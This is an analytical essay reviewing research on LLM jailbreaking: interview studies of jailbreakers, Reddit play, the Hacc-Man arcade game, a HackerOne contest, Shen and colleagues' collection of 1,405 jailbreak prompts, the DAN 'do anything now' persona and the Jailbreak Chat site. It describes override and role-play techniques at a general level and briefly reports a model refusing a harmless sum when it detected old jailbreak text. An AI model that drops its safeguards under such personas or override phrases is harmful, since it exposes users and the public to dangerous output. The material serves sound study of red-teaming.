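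The researchers, too, sometimes mixed explanation with description. One participant said that a model could become distracted by one set of priorities and let something past. In the first version of the paper, Inie and colleagues called this "latent space distraction", after the internal numerical space in which a model represents text. The participant then added, "I don't know if it's right or not." The published version shortens the name to "distraction", which is better because nobody had looked inside the model. It also cuts the participant's last sentence, which is a pity, because his doubt is as informative about how he worked as his theory is.

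### Prompts that stopped working

All of this dates from the winter of 2022–23. Participants saw approaches stop working from week to week over the interview period, and by the time the paper came out, many of the techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. Inie and colleagues attribute this partly to the community's openness, since developers could read about an attack as easily as anyone else.

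The researchers call prompts fragile for this reason. They also found that techniques went out of date sooner than strategies. One participant had heard that the classic form of prompt injection seemed not to work at all on a model from the AI company Anthropic. He was surprised that it might have lasted only "from early 2022 to late 2022". Another called prompt injection a security hole that nobody could currently fix. Both could have been right, because a model can learn to ignore one familiar wording while the underlying weakness remains.

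Participants also disagreed about what would come next. One expected attackers to replace English with very precise instructions that would confuse models in unforeseeable ways. Another thought the hardest attacks to stop would exploit real uncertainty about whether an answer is appropriate. Developers can train a model to recognize a crude override, but they can't settle every borderline case in advance because people disagree about those cases.

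Inie told Dolan that particular wordings rarely transfer between models, but the reasoning behind them usually does. One argument for the taxonomy in the published paper is that later classifications of jailbreaks contain mostly the same categories. This is some evidence that the categories describe real practices, but weaker evidence that the attacks still work, because researchers can keep classifying an attack long after it stops working. Several of the later classifications may also describe the same widely copied prompts, in which case they aren't independent confirmation.

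### Knowing more than they could say

If a particular wording works for only a few weeks, an experienced jailbreaker's advantage must come from something else. One participant said that he had "a fair amount of intuition" about what a model could do, and that much of the skill was making snap judgments about which techniques would work. He was claiming tacit knowledge, a feel for models that he might not be able to put into words.

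To describe this skill, Inie and colleagues drew on *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), for which the philosopher Donald Schön studied engineers, architects, managers, psychotherapists and town planners. Schön argued that the best professionals know more than they can put into words, and that they rely less on formulas from graduate school than on improvisation learned in practice. He called this "reflection-in-action", which an online profile, *Donald Schon (Schön)*, describes as thinking on one's feet and building a new understanding of a situation as it unfolds. Two of the interviewees compared what they do to improvised theater.

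Inie and colleagues quote Schön as saying that such a practitioner's experiments explore, test a move and test a hypothesis at the same time. Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot has refused to write the customer a limerick about a cat, and she asks for a rhyming slogan about a sofa. She may be curious to see what happens, and she is also making a move toward the limerick and testing whether the bot refuses all verse or only requests about cats. If it writes the slogan, what she learns will shape her next message, although she might struggle to explain her plan if somebody interrupted her.

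The participants mostly worked this way and planned as they went. In a more expert example from NVIDIA's account of the study, a red teamer may back off when they sense that a model is about to refuse, or keep pushing when they sense that it is close to complying. Few people could write down a rule for telling these situations apart.

Interviews are an awkward way to study a skill like this. Schön and the organizational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished a person's *espoused theory*, which is what they say guides them, from their *theory-in-use*, which is what actually does. A jailbreaker may describe their work as breaching a fortress when they are mostly rewording a question politely. The live demonstrations helped because the researchers could compare what participants did with what they said. But participants had to think aloud as they worked, and their commentary left out whatever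 they couldn't put into words.

The interviewers may also have suggested some of the answers. In their guide, they told participants to imagine a toolbox and asked what was in it. They then told them to suppose that none of the tools worked and asked, "What intuitions might you use?" This makes it less surprising that several people spoke of toolboxes, or that intuition came up. The participant who preferred powders and potions is more convincing because he rejected the image the interviewers offered.

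### Problems with no stopping rule

Inie and colleagues explain the need for intuition by calling many attacks *wicked problems*, a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for public planning problems with no definite solution. Unlike a chess puzzle, which ends at checkmate, a city's work on poverty has no point at which it is finished. The city stops when money or patience runs out, or when somebody decides the result is good enough.

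Jailbreaking resembles this in some respects. Someone trying to make a chatbot say something shocking has no clear point at which to stop, because the next answer could always be more shocking. They also have no complete list of approaches to work through. One participant called the tasks "one-off" problems because either the goal or the model was usually new, so a method that worked last week might not help today.

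The comparison works less well for Rittel and Webber's claim that every solution to a wicked problem is a "one-shot operation", which Inie and colleagues apply to attacks as well. Rittel and Webber meant that a planner can't learn by trial and error, because a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. A person with a chatbot can try something, delete it and try again a minute later. Some goals also have a clear stopping rule. The participant who planted a secret in the model's instructions knew exactly when he had succeeded. Developers may have the more wicked problem in that respect, since they can never be sure that they have found the last weakness.

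Because retrying was easy, participants could rely on trial and error, which can get a person a long way without skill. Apart from the professional red teamers, most estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. The man who fell into a "trance state" of trial and error lost an hour or two at a time.

### What a hundred tries can do

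Suppose that each try has the same small chance of success, *p*, and that no try affects any other. The chance that one try fails is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If each try has a 12% chance of success, the chance that 20 tries all fail is about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

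| Chance per try | After 1 try | After 20 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 12% | 12% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The attack times that participants gave ranged from roughly 15 minutes to four hours. A person who made one try a minute, with a 1% chance of success each time, would have a 14% chance of succeeding within 15 minutes and a 91% chance within four hours. Two equally skilled people could therefore get very different results because one had more time.

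One participant complained about people who generate answers to a single prompt over and over, get something toxic 12 times out of 100 and announce that "the model is 12% toxic". The figure applies only to that prompt, which somebody probably wrote to get toxic answers, and not to the model's answers in general. It also doesn't measure how well a determined attacker would do. Someone who tries the prompt once has about a 12% chance of getting a toxic answer, while someone who tries it 20 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one.

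Even for that one prompt, 12% is only an estimate. With 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 20%. If the person tested many prompts and reported the most successful, the true rate is probably lower than 12%, because the best result is likely to be partly luck. A fair report would be that this prompt, on this version of the model and with these settings, got 12 toxic answers out of 100. That would still be more informative than a single screenshot. A search for possible failures doesn't measure how common they are. NVIDIA says that one failure is enough to show that the failure is possible, and that red teaming doesn't aim to measure how secure a model is.

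### Why real tries aren't independent

The calculation is a simplification. It is most accurate when someone repeatedly sends exactly the same prompt to the same model, each time in a new conversation. Even then, the person doesn't know the chance of success, which may be zero. Suppose that half of a hobbyist's goals have a 2% chance per try and the other half are impossible. The average is still 1%, but if he picks a goal at random and tries it 100 times, his chance of success is 43%, not 63%. A run of failures should make him suspect that the goal he picked is impossible.

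Within a single conversation, each attempt can affect later ones because the model's replies depend on the earlier messages. One participant complained that once the AI had put werewolves in a story, there was "no hope" of getting back to what he had been doing. He had to undo his steps until the werewolves were gone. An early refusal might spoil later attempts in the same way, and an early reply that partly complies might help them.

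People also change their prompts in response to what they see, as the idea of reflection-in-action describes. This should improve their chances, unless they are making small changes around a bad idea. The developer may also update the model, so later tries would be against a different version. The 63% figure therefore shows only the effect of repetition, and a real person's chance of success in 100 tries could be higher or lower.

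### Telling insight from persistence

If someone tries 100 different wordings once each, and every wording has a 1% chance of working, the odds are better than even that at least one will work. She will naturally see something clever in the successful prompt, perhaps a formal tone or an unusual adjective. But it was no better than the other 99, and it would fail 99 times out of 100 if she used it again.

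Stopping at the first success makes this mistake easier, because she credits whatever she changed last. A crowd can make the same mistake. If 100 people each try once and the one who succeeds posts a screenshot, everyone else sees the prompt that worked but not the 99 that failed. The remedy is to rerun the successful prompt many times, alongside one that failed. Most of the interviewees kept no organized record of their prompts or results, so they would have struggled to make this comparison afterwards.

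The interviewees' confidence is also a poor guide to how good their hunches were. An interviewer asked one participant whether any model could eventually be provoked into misbehaving. He said yes, and that he was trying to "think of any time we've not been able to succeed". That may be accurate, but people who can keep trying for as long as they like should nearly always succeed in the end. With a 1% chance per try, 500 tries would give them a 99% chance of at least one success. His team's record is therefore much better evidence that the models were vulnerable than that the team's hunches were good.

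Intuition could still help a great deal. If it raised the chance of success per try from 1% to 5%, someone would need only 20 tries to do as well as a novice with 100. It could also help people choose what to attempt. If the hobbyist with the impossible goals could recognize and avoid them, his chance of success would double, from 43% to 87%, even if his prompts got no better. Knowing when to give up on a conversation would also save time.

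Experience may help. In the laboratory study by Yu and colleagues, people who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to succeed more often, although people without technical training succeeded too. But a person can know a lot about jailbreaking without having good hunches, for instance by remembering other people's prompts.

Researchers could quite easily test whether the participant who trusted his snap judgments was right to do so. They could ask him to predict whether each prompt would work before he sent it, then compare his predictions with the results and with a beginner's guesses about the same prompts. Inie and colleagues were close to being able to do this, since they already had people thinking aloud in front of a live model, but they didn't report how often the hunches were wrong.

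## Jailbreaking as play: a Reddit ethnography and an arcade game

Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed jailbroke models for fun. In *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, Heuser and Vulpius (2026) give fun a bigger role, arguing that play is how people work out what a chatbot is. They conducted an online ethnography of early adopters on two large Reddit forums, r/chatgpt and r/midjourney (Midjourney generates images from written descriptions), and concluded that these users got to know the technology together, largely by playing with it.

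### How people tame a technology

Heuser and Vulpius rely on *domestication theory*, an account from media studies of how people fit a new technology into their lives and give it meaning. The name compares this process to taming wild animals. According to Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, Silverstone and two colleagues set out the idea in 1992, after a decade in which video recorders and home computers had joined the television in people's living rooms. Silverstone's group studied whole households, including their rules and arguments about who could use what, whereas some earlier research had focused on what an individual got out of a medium.

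They described four main processes. Suppose a family buys its first computer. *Appropriation* is how the family manages the computer's arrival in the home. *Objectification* is where they put it and how that place reflects its importance. *Incorporation* is how they fit it into their daily routine, and *conversion* is how they show it to other people, who also learn something about the family from it.

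Researchers applied the theory outside the home long before the Reddit study. Haddon mentions a 1996 study of computer hackers in clubs. *From Tutor to Confidant* (2025) applied the theory to students' use of ChatGPT and treated appropriation as a period of early experimentation. Public talk about the technology guides the students at first, and their own needs gradually replace it as their guide.

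On Reddit the processes can happen in an unusual order. The family might live with its computer for months before showing it off, whereas a Reddit user can post a screenshot minutes after first opening ChatGPT. Strangers reply with explanations, better jokes and things to try next, so the user finds out what ChatGPT is partly by showing it to other people.

### Three kinds of play

Heuser and Vulpius found three "modalities" of domestication: jailbreaking, roleplaying and playing "what if". In roleplaying, the user gives the model a character to play, and in "what if" the user gives it an imaginary situation. The three overlap. For example, the request in their paper's title is both a roleplay and a jailbreak, because the user wants the model to play a grandmother and tell them something that a chatbot should refuse to tell.

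In another study of the ChatGPT forum, *Interrogating AI*, Nikghalb and Cheng (2024) randomly sampled 372 of the 10,866 posts that users had written up to 9 January 2023. They classed 201 (54%) as playful and 47 as practical. The other 124 covered matters such as updates and technical problems.

Jailbreaking was a small part of the play. Nikghalb and Cheng classed 27 posts, or 7% of the sample, as "tricking", which means deceiving the model, usually to get around a restriction. Given the sample size, the true share in the forum was probably between 5% and 10%. Users more often asked the model for its opinions (62 posts), nonsense (49) or an impression of somebody or something (44). A post could belong to more than one category.

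In one example of this play, a user asked ChatGPT to talk like HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. ChatGPT declined, but its refusal began with "I'm afraid I can't do that", which is close to HAL's most famous line and made the reply funnier than a successful impression would have been.

Another user asked ChatGPT for a news story about a World Cup on the moon, and it wrote one with players in space suits and a sealed "Moonbubble" to keep out cosmic radiation. The request is a typical "what if", and the user didn't have to get around a refusal.

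In a third exchange, the user told ChatGPT to pretend it had no restrictions and then asked about its biggest pet peeve. It said, "people who don't follow the rules." The question was probably allowed without a jailbreak. Nikghalb and Cheng discuss this post under opinions rather than tricking, which seems right, because the jailbreak only set up the joke.

### From messing about to understanding

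Heuser and Vulpius describe this activity as *nontelic*, meaning that it has no purpose beyond itself. Jailbreakers usually have a definite target, but it may matter only within the game. The customer who spends ten messages coaxing a limerick out of the furniture shop's bot is trying to get the limerick even though she has no use for it.

Their argument starts with people who meet a technology without knowing what it is for. These people try things and post what happens, rather than choosing a task and looking for the best way to do it. Other users copy the idea, vary it and reply with their own results, until recognizable genres of post emerge. Heuser and Vulpius see these genres as an "entryway" for understanding the technology. Before typing anything, a newcomer who has read twenty failed impressions and ten successful ones has some idea of what the model will do.

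They also point out that generative AI is both the thing people are domesticating and something that helps them do it. Unlike a family with a new television, ChatGPT users could ask the new technology to write about itself. One user in Nikghalb and Cheng's sample had it write lyrics about people who keep asking AI stupid questions.

Research in other settings fits this account. In *Playing with à Chat(GPT)?*, a French-language anthropological study based partly on observations in universities, Obadia (2024) found that play mattered as much as more "rational" factors in how people became familiar with ChatGPT. *Becoming a Generative AI User* combined observation of Reddit communities with interviews of software developers to trace how they learned from one another to use AI, recognize its effects and enjoy it. That sequence comes from the sociologist Howard Becker's account of how people become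 marijuana users.

This is good evidence that play and learning went together, but weaker evidence that play caused the learning, because the people who played most may also have read most about the technology. "Understanding" is also ambiguous. In domestication theory, people have made sense of a technology once it has a place and a meaning in their lives, even if they are quite wrong about how it works. The user who asked about pet peeves, for example, might have come to feel more at home with ChatGPT while wrongly believing that a second, franker version was hidden behind the polite one.

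### An arcade machine for jailbreaking

Inie later helped build a game that lets people try jailbreaking. *Hacc-Man* (Valentim, Falk and Inie, 2024) describes a 1980s-style arcade cabinet with a joystick, a keyboard and three buttons. The game also has a web version. The player chooses one of six chatbot opponents and can spend as long as they like trying to talk it into breaking its instructions. The chatbots run on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemma 1.1.

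| Opponent | The player has to make it | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Children's storyteller | Swear | Straying from its purpose |
| Political news generator | State that Donald Trump legitimately won the 2020 election | Misinformation |
| Healthcare chatbot | Reveal another patient's health condition | Leak of personal data |
| Car dealership chatbot | Offer a free car | Misinformation |
| Recruiting assistant | Agree that the player is the only candidate worth considering | Misinformation |
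| City council chatbot | Reveal the mayor's home address | Leak of personal data |

A help button shows the instructions that the chatbot is following, which users of a commercial product normally can't see. The designers stored valid solutions for each challenge in advance, and the software declares a win when the chatbot produces one of them. ("Misinformation" is an odd label for the free car. A dealer would probably worry more about having to hand it over.)

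The first of the game's three aims is to make people aware of the risks of putting fragile models into everyday products. The second is to raise players' *self-efficacy*, their belief that they can handle these systems. Valentim and colleagues reason that people usually ask a chatbot for help, while in the game they act as its intruder or master, and that practice and a few wins should make them more confident. They call this a hypothesis and say the effect may be slight.

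The game's third aim is to study how different people approach the same problem, so it records what players type, along with their age, gender and previous experience with language models. The designers also suggest using jailbreaking as a test of creativity, because a player has to think of many different ideas and then judge which are good. Existing tests ask people for things like unusual uses for an object, and judges have to decide how creative the answers are, whereas a Hacc-Man player succeeds if the chatbot offers the car.

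This plan's most useful feature is that the game saves failed prompts, which people rarely post on Reddit. Researchers could then compare the winning prompts with all the losing ones.

Valentim and colleagues presented the game in Copenhagen in July 2024 and said they expected to release the data. They don't appear to have published any results from players since, so there is no evidence yet about whether the game makes people more aware of risks or more confident. Someone who loses to all six opponents might well leave less confident. The prompts alone couldn't show a change in confidence. Players would have to rate their confidence before and after playing, and the published design doesn't include this.

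### The man who sabotaged a robot

In the work-in-progress paper *F\*ck Around and Find Out*, O'Neill (2025) proposes that novices could learn how AI systems work by deliberately misusing them. A participant in a 2022 experiment, who was supposed to be teaching a robot about animals, inspired her.

In each of 50 rounds, the participant and the robot saw pictures of three animals. The participant silently chose one and gave the robot its category, such as "mammal". The robot guessed the animal, then learned from whether it was right. In one round, the animals were a pike, a lynx and an earthworm, and the robot picked the lynx after Participant 5 pressed "insect" by mistake.

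He wondered why. From then on he gave wrong labels on purpose, and tried to predict how the robot would fail before he pressed each one. He called this his "fuck around and find out strategy". He eventually concluded that the number of legs was affecting the robot's guesses, and he was right, because the researchers had accidentally given leg count far too much influence. That would explain the first mistake, since the lynx was the only one of the three animals with any legs.

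Participant 5 stumbled on a good method when he made a prediction, tested it and reached an explanation that the robot's builders could check. But he was only one participant, and the robot wasn't a language model. It sorted animals by a short list of features, so a persistent person had a fair chance of finding the faulty one. A chatbot has no such list, and it may answer the same question differently next time. Novices who think they know why a jailbreak worked usually have nobody to ask whether they are right.

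O'Neill's claims about language models are therefore still proposals. She suggests that jailbreaking could give novices the kind of insight Participant 5 had, and that workers who learn this way would be more critical of the AI systems their employers give them. To explore this, she planned a one-day workshop around Hacc-Man. Small groups would first show how they think AI works, for instance by drawing it as a creature with labelled anatomy. They would then repeatedly play the game, review their conversations and revise the drawing.

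O'Neill planned to record everything and look for "signs of learning", such as a participant putting forward a hypothesis about the system, rather than test participants before and after the workshop. This suits an early study of how people think, but it can't show whether their thinking improved, because a participant can put forward a wrong hypothesis as fluently as a right one. No results from the workshop seem to be available.

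A simple experiment could test the main claim. One group of novices would spend an hour jailbreaking a chatbot while another spent an hour using it normally. Both groups would then predict how an unfamiliar chatbot would respond to new requests. If the jailbreakers predicted better, that would be evidence that jailbreaking teaches people something that ordinary use doesn't. *Playful Interactions with AI*, from Nikghalb and Cheng's research group, HCD Lab, lists two follow-up projects as ongoing: a literature review on how design can encourage curiosity and a story-based game about the pitfalls of language models.

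### Tinkering and games with a target

Hacc-Man players know from the start what they have to make the chatbot say. Most people on the Reddit forums tinkered without a fixed target, or changed their target whenever something more interesting came up. These two kinds of play tend to lead to different discoveries.

Tinkerers can find failures that nobody had thought to look for. One user in Nikghalb and Cheng's sample got ChatGPT to display a hidden block of text containing the current date, which it normally said it didn't know. Others found that it called 27 a prime number and couldn't reliably list six-letter words. Another asked whether there was a limit on requests, and ChatGPT said there wasn't. A few messages later, the user got an error notice because they had made too many requests that hour. It would be hard to design a contest to find that last failure without already having seen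 it.

Tinkerers rarely find out how common a failure is or how hard it is to produce, because they move on when they get bored. A game with a fixed target is much better for this because many people attempt the same thing. The security company HackerOne ran a contest with 11 challenges, and 504 people signed up and 217 played. According to *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* (CTF stands for "capture the flag", a type of hacking contest), 98.2% of active teams completed the introductory task but only 34.1% completed the last one. The company concluded that many filters that check one message at a time were trivial to get past, while layered defenses frustrated even skilled players.

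A large drop like this is informative, though some of it may reflect players giving up rather than stronger defenses. The figures also apply only to the 11 things the organizers thought of. Hacc-Man has the same limitation. If a player got the children's storyteller to explain calmly how to run away from home, that would arguably be worse than a swear word, but the software would not count it as a win.

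Some games fall between these two kinds of play. In *Prompt Override*, a hacking game in which a language model simulates a computer's operating system, the puzzles are fixed but players can solve them in ways the designers didn't plan. Researchers could also use the two kinds of play in sequence. For example, if someone fooling around with the furniture shop's bot discovers that it will write limericks, a game designer could then ask 200 people to get one from it, to learn how easy this is and who can do it.

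### What gets a laugh

Play also affects which failures people share. A World Cup on the moon is funny enough to post. Slightly wrong advice from a chatbot about a common medicine could hurt many more people than any joke, but it isn't funny and most readers wouldn't notice it. So a playful forum is likely to be good at finding startling failures but bad at finding dull ones, even when they are serious.

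Playful jailbreaking can still produce harmful material. The tricking posts in Nikghalb and Cheng's sample included a hate letter to OpenAI that ChatGPT signed "Hatefully yours", but also instructions for making a weapon. The player may have wanted only to see whether the trick would work, but anyone who read the post could use the instructions.

Laughter can also make a serious failure look trivial. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined how members of online communities responded when other users posted harmful chatbot output, some of it seriously abusive. Many replied with irony, memes or enthusiasm. Humor and entertainment was the most prominent theme, accounting for over a quarter of the topics the researchers identified in the replies. The output didn't necessarily come from jailbreaks, and some people may joke about things that disturb them. Still, a newcomer reading the replies would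 learn to treat such output as funny.

### Is jailbreaking really this playful?

The research probably makes jailbreaking look more playful than it is. Nikghalb and Cheng chose Reddit partly because people often post playfully there. They ended their sample at 9 January 2023 partly because an OpenAI update that day imposed stricter limits, leaving less room for play. They also replaced any sampled post marked "not safe for work" with the next one. Each choice was sensible, but together they favor lighthearted posts from an unusually free period.

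Their definition of play has a similar effect. They counted an interaction as playful if it served no practical purpose outside the AI, and they treated tricking as a type of play. They judged the user's intent from the comments and the user's own explanation, but someone who really wanted forbidden instructions had good reason to present the request as fun. We therefore can't tell from the 27 posts what share of jailbreaks were playful.

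Nikghalb and Cheng first looked at the 200 posts with the most comments, but found them repetitive and skewed toward controversy, so they switched to a random sample. An ethnographer who reads a forum as its members do will see many posts that members have voted up or argued about, and these may not be typical of what most users do.

Language and age also matter. Both Reddit studies looked at early adopters on English-language forums, and early adopters tend to be keener on a new technology than people who take it up later because their school or employer expects them to. Obadia's French study makes it less likely that playing with ChatGPT is peculiar to English-speaking Reddit, though it concerns play in general and not jailbreaking. The students in *From Tutor to Confidant* used ChatGPT, as the title suggests, in ways they would be unlikely to post for laughs.

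A study of public posts misses people who quietly wanted an answer, but it also misses the many who must have made a chatbot say something silly, laughed and told nobody, so the bias runs in both directions. The arcade game has a simpler problem, which is that people who walk up to a cabinet called Hacc-Man and start typing have already decided that jailbreaking sounds like fun.

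## How finds are shared, credited and improved

Inie and colleagues identified "team effort" as one of the five traits of jailbreaking, although the people they interviewed had no team in common. One participant was in various group chats with people who jailbroke models on Twitter. When someone posted something weird and interesting, the others would adopt the idea or use it to come up with their own. He called this "exactly like improv" because they kept messing around with the same idea.

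Participants also used Reddit, Discord and Slack, and mentioned that people shared attacks on TikTok. They exchanged ideas, rules of thumb and encouragement.

### Giving credit

Interviewees borrowed freely, but Inie and colleagues found that they generally refused to take credit for others' ideas. One, who had written a blog post full of jailbreaks, worried that the interviewers had got the wrong impression: "I didn't come up with all of that stuff." He had collected other people's examples and added his own analysis, and he pointed out that readers could still see the original posters' icons or initials.

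People would be likely to say this in a recorded interview, but lying about it would also have been risky in such a small circle. The norm may be weaker on a large forum. It may also depend on the format, since a screenshot usually shows who posted it, while a prompt copied as text can easily lose its author's name.

One of the professional red teamers who borrowed from Twitter said that his team had started with an academic framework for attacking models that output a number. When they turned to models that wrote text, they went back to "square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Professionals from different employers also had an invitation-only Slack group, so they could read the hobbyists' posts without the hobbyists seeing their messages to one another.

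### Screenshots and jumbled notes

Some participants kept no organized records. One described his notes as "kind of a jumbled mess", and another had his scattered between an app on his Apple devices and discussion threads on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Another participant, by contrast, scored models in a spreadsheet and hoped to cover 100 of them. Inie and colleagues point out that professionals in other fields also tend to think they should be better organized.

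Most of the community's knowledge was in screenshots scattered across the internet, so a few people gathered examples into annotated collections. A screenshot may not show the earlier messages or the model version.

Whole conversations are more informative than screenshots. ShareGPT, a website that has since closed, encouraged people to share their wildest conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) used these along with chats collected from a hacking community at the DEF CON security conference. In most of the sample the researchers read, people were asking general knowledge questions or testing what the model could do, rather than attempting a jailbreak. They were probably preparing for a later attempt. If so, screenshots leave out much of the work behind a jailbreak.

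### Who posted 1,405 jailbreaks

Interviews can't show what happened to a prompt after somebody posted it. Shen and colleagues could follow this better because they knew where, when and by which account most of their 1,405 jailbreak prompts had been posted.

One study found 803 accounts that had posted at least one jailbreak. Of these, 632 (79%) had posted only one, together supplying about 45% of the jailbreaks collected. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account shared 36 on three Discord servers between February and October 2023. Its owner discussed strategy with other users and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models, such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

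Shen and colleagues conclude from the users who posted only once that amateurs do most of the sharing. That is probably true, but the number of posts is poor evidence for it, since a professional might post one jailbreak and an amateur might post 36.

Shen and colleagues found that people had changed where they shared jailbreaks. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites that collect prompts supplied over 75%. This was a move to one website, FlowGPT, since the other two websites in the study had no prompts dated later than June. The figures are good evidence that FlowGPT became popular, but they don't show that jailbreakers had abandoned forums. Shen and colleagues think that forums became places to promote prompts that users had packaged with a model on a website.

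### 131 clusters of text

The 131 "jailbreak communities" that Shen and colleagues report are clusters of similar prompts that an algorithm found, not groups of people.

The researchers first compared every pair of prompts by *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Turning "cat" into "cart", for example, takes one insertion. They used these distances to score each pair's similarity, and linked the pairs that scored above 0.5. Then they ran the Louvain algorithm to find groups of prompts with many links inside the group and few to prompts outside it.

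One "community" could therefore include two strangers who posted versions of the same prompt on different websites, but not two friends who wrote very different prompts. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) could spread the misunderstanding by crediting Shen and colleagues with identifying 131 jailbreak communities "over platforms such as Reddit and Discord". Most readers would take that to mean 131 groups of users, but the prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets.

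The clusters are still useful for tracing how a prompt spreads. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts, which an average of two accounts posted over 42 days. In clusters with more than nine prompts, an average of 24 accounts posted them over 208 days.

The most widely spread cluster of jailbreak prompts used DAN ("do anything now"), an unrestricted character that users told ChatGPT to play. The first DAN prompt appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later, and the last one in the collection dates from October. Jailbreaks in general tended to start on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later.

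One cluster of prompts spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to a website and 142 to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord comments in which users asked one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Inie and colleagues heard little of this attitude, but they had recruited people who were already posting publicly.

Discord remained important after 2023. *PrompTrend* (2025), which monitored online communities for new jailbreaks, found that 43% of the jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. Developers who watch only formal collections of attacks will tend to see a jailbreak after a community has refined it.

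### Did the prompts get better?

A cluster of variants shows that people kept changing a prompt, but not that the changes helped. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks averaged 555 *tokens* (the words and word pieces a model processes), about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts. They also found that jailbreaks got longer over the year. The longest appeared in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. People were plausibly adding text to get past the new safeguards.

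The extra text may have done very little. The researchers tested 55 jailbreaks from the largest clusters on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the correlation between length and success was 0.156, weak enough to be chance. Longer prompts might have helped more on the newer versions that people wrote them for. But some of the additions were probably superstition, since people often didn't know why a prompt worked.

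Popular prompts weren't much more effective than obscure ones. The 55 prompts from the largest clusters got an answer to a forbidden question 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for 129 prompts from smaller clusters. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further, but this gap is too small to explain why some lasted most of a year and others disappeared within weeks. A funny character or a well-timed post might matter as much as effectiveness.

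These success rates are out of date. The average for the same 55 prompts fell to 10.3% on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released in November 2023. *PrompTrend* found rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from GitHub. It used different prompts and models from Shen and colleagues, so the drop from their figures doesn't measure how much safeguards improved.

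### Jailbreak Chat

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes Jailbreak Chat, a website started in early 2023 by Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington. The site made jailbreaks much easier to find by gathering prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with some of Albert's own. Visitors could submit more, try other people's and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked. Albert also wrote a newsletter, which he said had several thousand followers.

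Albert saw a refusal as a puzzle. He told Metz that getting past one was like a video game, "like you just unlocked that next level". But models change, and one prompt on Jailbreak Chat that got past the original ChatGPT worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that jailbreakers and companies would be in "sort of a race".

Many people could try the same prompt and vote on it, so one lucky success was less likely to mislead everyone. But the voters may have asked for different things, and a vote was weak evidence that the prompt would still work two months later.

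According to Freethink's *How ChatGPT “jailbreakers” are turning off the AI’s safety switch*, Albert adapted one prompt from the blog *Pirate Wires* because the simple role-playing that had worked on GPT-3.5 worked less well on GPT-4. The invented name of the prompt's main character is among the most distinctive words in one of the large clusters that Shen and colleagues found. In that cluster, 39 accounts posted related prompts between March and December 2023.

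Jailbreak Chat didn't last long. Shen and colleagues found 79 prompts there, none from after May 2023. Academics were already using the site by then, and an early study by Liu and colleagues sorted 78 of its prompts into ten types.

### Posting a jailbreak can kill it

A jailbreaker who publishes a find may get credit for it and warn the public about a weakness. The developer can also read the post and may then block the jailbreak.

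Inie and colleagues call this a paradox. Some participants disliked how models behaved after developers had fixed the vulnerabilities. One complained of "anodyne waffly answers", and another said the models had incurable "LinkedIn brain". A third worried that if models made false statements only rarely, people would forget what these looked like and stop checking for them.

When Shen and colleagues gave the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 jailbreaks that no longer worked, along with a harmless question such as the sum of 1 and 1, it refused to answer. They suspected that OpenAI had responded to the jailbreaks by adding a safeguard against the prompts themselves. Small changes of wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, so the safeguard was fairly shallow.

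OpenAI may have learned about the jailbreaks from public posts or from people's use of ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can receive a copy of a jailbreak whenever someone uses it.

In early 2023, OpenAI's attitude to people who found jailbreaks was mixed. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push its models to their limits, but that it might warn, suspend or ban someone who continually broke its policies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." He also said the company was considering paying people to report weaknesses.

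### The case for posting openly

Albert gave three reasons in his newsletter for publishing his jailbreaks, according to Freethink. He wanted other people to build on his work, because he thought a thousand enthusiasts would find more weaknesses than ten experts in a lab. He also wanted to expose the values that companies had built into their models in private. Finally, he thought striking examples would get people outside the technology world talking about AI.

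The first reason is the strongest. Nearly half of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected came from people who posted only once, and a lab would have struggled to hire them all. But anyone who wants to misuse a prompt can build on it too. A Jailbreak Chat user sent Albert a prompt that could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. In such a case, a jailbreaker could warn the public by describing the failure without sharing the prompt, though other enthusiasts would then have less to work with.

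The second reason assumes that a jailbroken answer shows what a model is really like. It might, but if the user has told the model to play a villain, the answer may show only how the model writes villains. Asking the model many ordinary questions and comparing its answers would often be a better way to find bias.

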